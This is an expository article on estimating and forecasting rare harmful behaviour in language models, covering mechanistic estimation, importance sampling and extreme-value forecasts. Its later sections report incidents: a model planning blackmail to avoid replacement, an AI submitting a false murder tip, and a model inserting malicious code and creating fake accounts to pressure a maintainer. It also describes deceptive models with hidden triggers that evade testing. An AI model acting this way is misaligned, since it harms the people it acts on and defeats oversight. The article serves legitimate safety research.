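All these results come from models with at most four layers. A developer who feared one particular token could block it, but harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. The words in real prompts are also related, unlike strings of independent tokens, and this could make the independence assumptions more or less accurate.

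Because QLD and GA-AMLS work on activations, they may count internal states that no text can produce, and neither provides an input that would reveal the mistake. Parulekar and Liu therefore don't regard such estimates as safety guarantees and recommend checking them against real inputs.

Sampling methods have so far made more progress on complete answers. Angell and colleagues draw harmful text from a steered model and reweight it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to partly written answers from larger models.

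## Computing rare-event probabilities from a network's weights

A network's weights determine its response to every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Someone who understood the weights well enough could therefore calculate how often the network produces a harmful output without seeing one. ARC's research programme on *mechanistic estimation* aims to do this. It starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and works out how the weights transform it, whereas QLD needs sample runs of the model.

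### Catastrophes too rare to find

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center made the case for this approach with an imaginary AI engineering assistant, M, which suggests an action for each project description x. A second model, the *catastrophe detector* C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Developers can use C during training, but running it on every output after release would cost too much. They want to know

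$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

where D is a distribution of project descriptions.

The usual safeguard is *adversarial training*, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and developers retrain the model until those inputs are harmless. This does nothing about inputs that the red team misses. Users may search harder than the red team did, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

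Such a model would probably still mistake a test for a real opportunity once in a while. If that happened once in a trillion inputs, no red team would see it. But the probability would be far higher than for a harmless model, because a catastrophic plan is too complex to produce by accident. A rough estimate could therefore be enough to tell the two models apart. Instead of finding a working attack, the red team could supply a process for generating inputs, and the estimate would show how likely that process is to cause a catastrophe.

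To get the estimate, ARC treats M followed by C as one long network and models the activations layer by layer:

1. Choose a simple family of distributions, such as multivariate normal distributions, and describe the inputs with one of them.
2. At each layer, find the member of the family that best matches the result of applying that layer.
3. After the last layer, read off the probability of a 1.

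With normal distributions, the best match by KL divergence has the same means and covariances as the true result. But normal distributions describe rare features poorly, so ARC also considered building each layer's distribution from independent features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. A method that fits typical activations could still omit a "lethality" feature that is almost always inactive, because omitting it would barely worsen the fit. ARC left open how to ensure that such features are kept.

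### The conjecture that calculation can match sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gave the programme a benchmark. In its simplest example, which resembles the earlier one of three neurons, a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates takes roughly 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

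The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that makes calculation at least as good as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation whose length is at most proportional to theirs, and a tolerance ε. It may use about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most

$$\varepsilon^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{output})$$

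which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. The full conjecture therefore requires accurate answers on average over random questions about the same network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not formally define. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the working rule that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs are checked and all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation showed why the other inputs should also give 1. The rule is strict because a deceptive model's behaviour in tests may not represent its behaviour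 elsewhere.

ARC believes the conjecture because it holds that any gap too large to be chance must have a cause, which the explanation can include. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only ten of the bits matter, checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits gives the exact answer.

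Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that the conjecture, if true, would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing any games.

### Carrying a distribution through a layer

Wu and colleagues use *cumulant propagation*, a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one. At each step of the network, the method updates the cumulants up to a chosen maximum order K.

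Each layer first multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W. This step is exact. If z = Wx, then

$$\kappa[z_i] = \sum_a W_{ia}\,\kappa[x_a], \qquad \kappa[z_i, z_j] = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia}W_{jb}\,\kappa[x_a, x_b]$$

where κ stands for a cumulant. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, fourth-order cumulants need four, and so on.

The layer then applies an activation function to each result. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If its input Z is standard normal, the mean of the output is

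$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

The average of Z² is 1, and by symmetry half of this comes from positive values of Z, so the average of the squared output is 0.5. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399², or about 0.341. The output is no longer normal, since half of its values are exactly 0. Its third cumulant is about 0.326.

For two neurons, the method also needs the covariance of their outputs. If their inputs are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, this covariance is a series:

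$$\operatorname{Cov} = 0.25\,\rho + 0.080\,\rho^2 + 0.007\,\rho^4 + \dots$$

The series comes from a *Hermite expansion*, which expresses the activation function as a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. The algorithm keeps only the first few terms. When ρ is 0.1, the first term alone gives 0.0250, close to the true value of 0.0258. When ρ is 1, as when a neuron is paired with itself, the first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341.

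In a random network of width n (n neurons per layer), correlations between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, so dropping terms causes less error as the network gets wider. But the error in the variances wouldn't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

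Width also helps because sums of many outputs are closer to normal. The skewness of one ReLU output (its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation) is 1.64. It falls to 1.16 for the sum of two independent outputs and to 0.10 for the sum of 256. Even this small skewness matters in the tail. A normal variable is more than four standard deviations above its mean about once in 32,000 draws. The standard correction for a skewness of 0.10 raises this to about once in 15,000.

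### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested ways to estimate each network's average output over standard normal inputs, using networks with random weights. In a network of width n, one run takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². They proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε², which is fewer by a factor of n.

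The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a target ε² of about 1/n² or smaller, and it applies to the error averaged over random weights. The gain arises because tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. For example, ignoring constant factors, tracking means and covariances at a width of 256 takes about as much compute as 256 runs but is as accurate as 65,536 runs.

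Constant factors and depth matter a great deal in practice. Wu and colleagues measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples and compared methods that used the same number of arithmetic operations. At a width of 256, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L as (L/n)ᴷ, so going from four layers to eight would multiply it by 16 when K is 4. The algorithms also often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimized them for the hardware.

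To compute the probability of a rare event, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had four hidden layers and a width of 256. The researchers used cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much compute as 5,695 runs.

If an event occurs once in 5,695 inputs, an estimate from 5,695 samples typically has an error as large as the probability itself, so sampling is no better than guessing 0. For an event 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000, the typical error from the same number of samples is ten times the probability. Cumulant propagation had an error of less than 30% at that level. It continued to beat sampling and three other baselines until the probability fell to about 1 in 57 million.

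This is much better than QLD's original result against search, but the problem is also easier. In a wide random network, the rare event lies in the tail of a nearly normal distribution. ARC ultimately wants to detect hidden triggers, and the weights of these networks contain none.

### Deriving a probability instead of dividing it

Mechanistic estimation derives the total that a Shapley attribution takes as given and divides among features. Researchers can test the derived probability against brute-force sampling and may find it wrong, whereas Shapley scores always add up to the total, whatever caused the risk. In this sense, mechanistic estimation is the strongest kind of explanation of a distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* defines an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss.

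The difference matters most for events nobody has observed. If B's rare value in the earlier two-part total is missing from the sample, no attribution can assign any credit to it, but a calculation that starts from B's distribution still includes it.

A probability computed from a network's weights doesn't identify the feature responsible for the event or provide an input that triggers it. The explanation behind the probability may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. ARC intends the explanation for an algorithm to use, and doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

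### Training against the estimate

A developer could still use such an estimate to make a model safer, because its gradient shows how changing each weight would change the probability. ARC calls adjusting the weights this way *mechanistic training*. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on sampled inputs. If a dangerous event occurs once in a billion inputs, a training run with 10 million inputs has a 99% chance of never including it, and so of never discouraging it. Mechanistic training could reduce the event's probability without an example of it.

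Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Mechanistic training worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with the same computation per step. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the smaller network became less random. They also cite earlier work on training small image classifiers in a similar way, using only means and covariances.

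A mechanistic estimate also has to be more reliable when used for training than when used only for measurement. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, warns in his critique of the programme that unless the estimate is very reliable, training could lower the estimated probability without lowering the real one.

### Trained networks

The main limitation is that the guarantees cover only random networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that drops them may discard what the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case because training starts from random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation after each training step to show which cumulants to track.

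ARC hopes that building this explanation will take no longer than training the network, so doing both would take at most twice as long as training alone. It wants to track the network throughout training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

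So far, the results on trained networks come from tiny models. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center analysed networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Does not match sampling |

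The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into wedges and applies a different linear formula in each. In the two wedges where it makes errors, the formula weights the two input numbers equally to within about 1 part in 2,048. The errors therefore fill a sliver next to the line where the numbers are equal. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

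This case-by-case method doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what several of the 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far. They couldn't turn this partial understanding into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

Public work later in 2026 still used random networks, but deeper ones. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate average activations from the weights. They described methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks had 32 layers and a width of 256 in the first phase, and 16 layers and a width of 1,024 in the second, which closed in October. In both phases, the computing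 budget allowed roughly 65,000 runs of each network.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one entry that carried means, second moments and a compressed form of the third cumulants through all 32 layers. It used a trained component to make up for the information it dropped. Sampling was still the leading approach in the first phase, according to *predicting a network without running*, an account by jamesrahenry, a participant.

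### Correlations that the calculation misses

Assuming independence can also make a risk estimate far too low. In the earlier example of 20 features with one hidden cause, it gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ when the risk is 1 in 100. Each additional feature would lower the estimate another hundredfold without changing the risk.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how layer-by-layer modelling creates this problem. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 about equally often, in no simple pattern. A network's first layer computes h(x) and passes on both x and the result. Its second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. A model of the activations that is too simple to capture h treats the two results as independent coin flips, so it estimates the probability of a match as 50% instead of 100%.

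ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed for this reason, and cumulant propagation has the same flaw. A better method would have to model all the layers together to detect that both layers do the same computation. ARC's broader reply is that an estimate needs only the correlations that training selected. Training was efficient enough to find them, so a parallel process might find them too. No one has yet shown this for a realistic network.

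Some correlations are in the data but not in the network. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at the same time. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 in a trillion that a prompt has all three. If the same two prompts have all three properties, the true rate is 25 million times higher. The model's weights may contain no information about whether the properties occur together.

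The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that facts about users, such as how often they ask for help with homework, must be measured. It considers this safe because nothing has shaped the data to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to them. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who returned to ARC in 2026 adds that its methods should explain everything inside a purely computational system, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world would need separate treatment. Even with this clearer division, measurement can't settle how often a dangerous combination occurs if it is too rare to appear in the data.

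### Long outputs and imperfect detectors

Matolcsi argues that long outputs are hard to handle. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. Countless unlikely stories could end that way, and he thinks estimating their total probability is clearly impossible. If the model can search the web, the estimate must also account for what it might find.

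The results on depth suggest that this would be hard. A chat model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens applies about 100,000 layers in sequence. At a width of 10,000, the ratio L/n in the conjectured error would be 10, so tracking more cumulants would make the estimate worse. Trained language models may behave quite differently from random networks, but a successful method would have to exploit that difference.

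The calculation would also have to cover all of the detector's reasoning, and the detector would probably be a weaker, trusted AI with plenty of time to examine each action. It doesn't have to be perfect, because even a small chance of catching a catastrophe raises the estimate for a dangerous model. But if the detector can never recognize some catastrophes, a model that accounts for this could look safe. And if the detector flags harmless actions more often than a deceptive model slips up, the estimate can't distinguish a deceptive model from a safe one.

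A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that developers cannot include in any test. In an example that Matolcsi attributes to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The correct factors have an astronomically low probability under any distribution that developers can write down, so even a perfect estimate of the probability that the model misbehaves would be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledges the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution when he wrote.

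ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the programme depends on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if the approach is failing, ARC will learn this within 6 to 12 months.

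## Estimating and forecasting harmful outputs of chat models

No current method can compute a chat model's harm rate from its weights, so researchers have to sample its answers. Angell and colleagues tested how much harmful behavior researchers can miss by checking only one answer. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark, without the adversarial wording known as jailbreaks. Each model gave one *greedy* answer, in which it always writes its most probable next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

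| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were harmful for about 5 requests, while repeated sampling found harmful answers to about 232. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more.

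Errors by the judge could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. But the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those flags were wrong, similar errors on Llama-3.1-8B couldn't account for most of its 74.0%.

Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples doesn't show that a request is safe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the probability of eliciting a harmful answer could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

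### Measuring a rate with fewer samples

The experiment required more than 3 million answers per model. To reduce the number of answers needed, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer the model along an internal direction linked to the behaviour, which makes harmful answers common enough to measure, and then reweight the answers to estimate the rate without steering.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the original model's answers, which makes the weights more uneven and the estimate less stable. The researchers therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that gave the most stable estimates.

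They also tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user (*sycophancy*) and 20 that might lead it to invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than invented facts in these tests.

Brute-force sampling can check these estimates only when harmful answers are common enough to count. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. Even at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that many samples would contain only about ten harmful answers, so the brute-force estimate could easily be off by a factor of nearly two. Much lower estimates depend on the steered model producing every important kind of harmful answer, because importance sampling usually underestimates the rate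 when one is missing.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of closed models don't have.

### Rewording a request

An elicitation probability is specific to the exact wording of a request. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. The paraphrases were not jailbreaks and usually kept the meaning, but they often changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

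Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to one request about xenophobia was about 1 in a million, but for one of the request's 25 paraphrases the estimate was 19%. In another case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. No brute-force test could confirm the 5 in a trillion estimate, and picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the change. But plain sampling found harmful answers sooner for the paraphrases with the highest estimates, so at least part of the difference is real.

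A safety test that uses one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk. The obvious remedy is to estimate the rate for many wordings and treat the results as a sample from the distribution of queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 test queries exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 5,000 new queries will exceed it is 99.3%. Angell and colleagues tested this formula by using 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they divided the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

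### Forecasting the most dangerous query

The formula can't help with thresholds that no test query has crossed. A developer who tests 1,000 queries may need to know about the most dangerous of 100,000. Jones and colleagues make such forecasts with extreme value theory, according to which the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. They assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, fits after they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

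$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with p and can take any value from minus infinity to infinity, so a forecast converted back into a probability always lies between 0 and 1. For a distribution with a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is approximately a straight line for high scores:

$$\ln \Pr(\psi > s) \approx a s + b$$

The slope a is negative. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, setting the left side to ln(1/n) gives

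$$\psi_n \approx -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest expected score. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect once the model is in use.

For example, if the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query, the score rises by 0.41 between them. It should then rise by another 0.41 for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

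| Query | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | −2.63 |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | −1.81 |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | −1.41 |

The forecast of 1.7% is far above anything in the test. A user who sent that query 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the same line held for all queries, about 90% of the total risk from single answers would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000.

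Small measurement errors change the forecast a lot, though. If the probability for the one-in-1,000 query were about three times lower, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If that probability were about three times higher, the forecast would rise to 6.4%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first applied the method to queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before chat training.

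For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's forecasts missed the actual values, calculated from the average error in the logarithm.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
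| Share of queries above a threshold, from 100 test queries | 7 times | 2,000 times |
| Same, from 1,000 test queries | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 320 times |

The log-normal method uses every test query, so the many ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extremes. Its tail also falls faster than the straight line. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

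The average error, a factor of 50, is still large. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts improved with more test queries, and 86% were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000.

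Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be calculated without sampling. Harmful instructions can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a relevant keyword. In this test, the forecast of the highest probability was typically off by a factor of 1.5, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. But even this test only approximates harm, because a useless answer can contain the keyword.

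Another experiment involved no hostile users. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Misaligned answers included seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test had made such an answer more likely than not, the straight-line forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. The straight-line method was much better at forecasting how many prompts would make a misaligned answer more likely than not. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with 13,000 for the log-normal method. A model's multiple-choice answers may still be weak evidence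 of what it would do when it can act.

Even without knowing the exact risk, a red team with a fixed budget can use the forecasts to decide whether to generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

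The forecasts also tended to be too high, and more so the further they extended, possibly because the true curve bends downwards, as it would if the scores were normally distributed, while the fitted line continues straight. The longest extrapolation was to 1,000 times as many queries, so it isn't known whether the line would hold from a test of 1,000 queries to a day of use with a billion.

### Measuring a tail and explaining it

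A forecast of 1.7% might persuade a developer to delay a release, but it doesn't show what to change. To decide that, the developer needs to know which words, training data or internal features raise the rate. Finding out requires a tail attribution, or at least an experiment that changes one possible cause and measures the rate again.

The paraphrases show that wording affects the rate of harmful answers, because the model and the judge stayed the same. But most paraphrases changed several words at once, so they don't show which word was responsible. Removing one word at a time can help identify it, and importance sampling reduces the number of samples this takes. If a 50-word prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, estimating the rate to within about 10% after each removal would take about 50 million plain samples in total. Rough estimates from 500 steered samples per word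 would take 25,000.

Steering changes an internal feature of the model, and this clearly raises the harm rate. Reweighting the steered model's answers reproduced the original rates, so the steered model seems to give much the same harmful answers as the original. This doesn't show that the same feature causes the original model's rare failures, because a different part of the model, or an unlikely first word, could lead to the same answer.

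Researchers have also linked more complicated behaviour to a feature. In one test, an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant, learned that the company would soon replace it, and drafted a plan to blackmail an executive. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, Anthropic's interpretability team found an internal pattern it called "desperation" that rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. A monitor could track such a pattern before the model acts.

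Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports another explanation for such behaviour, which Anthropic believes originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The two explanations are compatible, since training data could create a tendency that an internal pattern later activates. But both came after researchers had seen the behaviour in a scenario designed to provoke it, so they don't show whether such explanations can predict an unknown failure.

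An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence about training. For a report in September 2026, the company simulated a simplified attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, based on a real incident that involved OpenAI. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can greatly raise the rate of a harmful behaviour unrelated to scoring. The error range around the 38% suggests about 50 runs. If each of the other models had a similar number, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%.

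### How the failures of 2026 came to light

Several failures in 2026 show how far these methods are from giving a warning in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of failure:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
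- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching webpages

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies.

The best-known case was a false murder tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random webpages. One page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia had a police tip form, and the model used it to submit an invented account of seeing someone in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*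 (2026) says nobody knew about it until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September.

A more serious incident occurred from 25 to 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had given models hacking exercises on a simulated network, with internet access and with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. In a statement quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute said the maintainer noticed the code and refused it.

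Such behaviour was not rare in the institute's exercises. Its incident report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs of the same exercises would have had about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Earlier tests didn't include the situation that produced it, and more samples of other situations wouldn't have helped.

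The incidents in Anthropic's September report support the same conclusion. In four hacking exercises from an outside partner, Claude models gained access to real systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. These three covered six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident emerged later. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

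When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary exercises are probably lower. Still, the incidents seem to have been rare mainly because the situation was rare, so sampling 10,000 answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts would probably have missed them.

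### Whether anything had anticipated them

Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents in its September report. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. But its earlier reports had described milder forms of the same two problems, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness, so it knew about this type of behaviour but not how severe it could become. UK AISI described the behaviour in its own incident as "possible, sustained, and new".

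Monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, put attempts to get around restrictions at under 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behaviour at under 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's safety documentation. These figures don't necessarily conflict with what happened later, because a low rate per completion can still mean that long tasks fail regularly. In one of the September incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions before it discovered the outside company's system. If every action had an independent 0.01% chance of breaking a restriction, the chance of at least one violation in 1,800 actions would be about 16%.

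Even accurate rates for everyday use would have revealed little about a misconfigured hacking exercise. Forecasts from extreme value theory have the same weakness because they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries, and they note that attackers may adapt and users may put models to new uses. If one query in a million is of a kind missing from the test and causes harm half the time, the highest scores among the test queries contain no information about that risk.

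### Changing the evidence

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI investigated which information had led Mythos 5 to attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they resumed the task just before the model submitted the malicious code. The model worked from a written summary of its progress, to which they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator answered all the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

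They measured whether Mythos 5 continued the attack and what it said when they asked about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

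This is close to a tail attribution for words, because it measures how the rate of a harmful action changes with the prompt. The added evidence explained the model's answers well but barely explained its actions. A warning system that relied on asking the model would have reported much less danger, even though the actual danger stayed the same. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

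The reasons Mythos 5 gave for attacking were also unreliable. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. They also suspect that training favours completing tasks, but call their evidence for this indirect.

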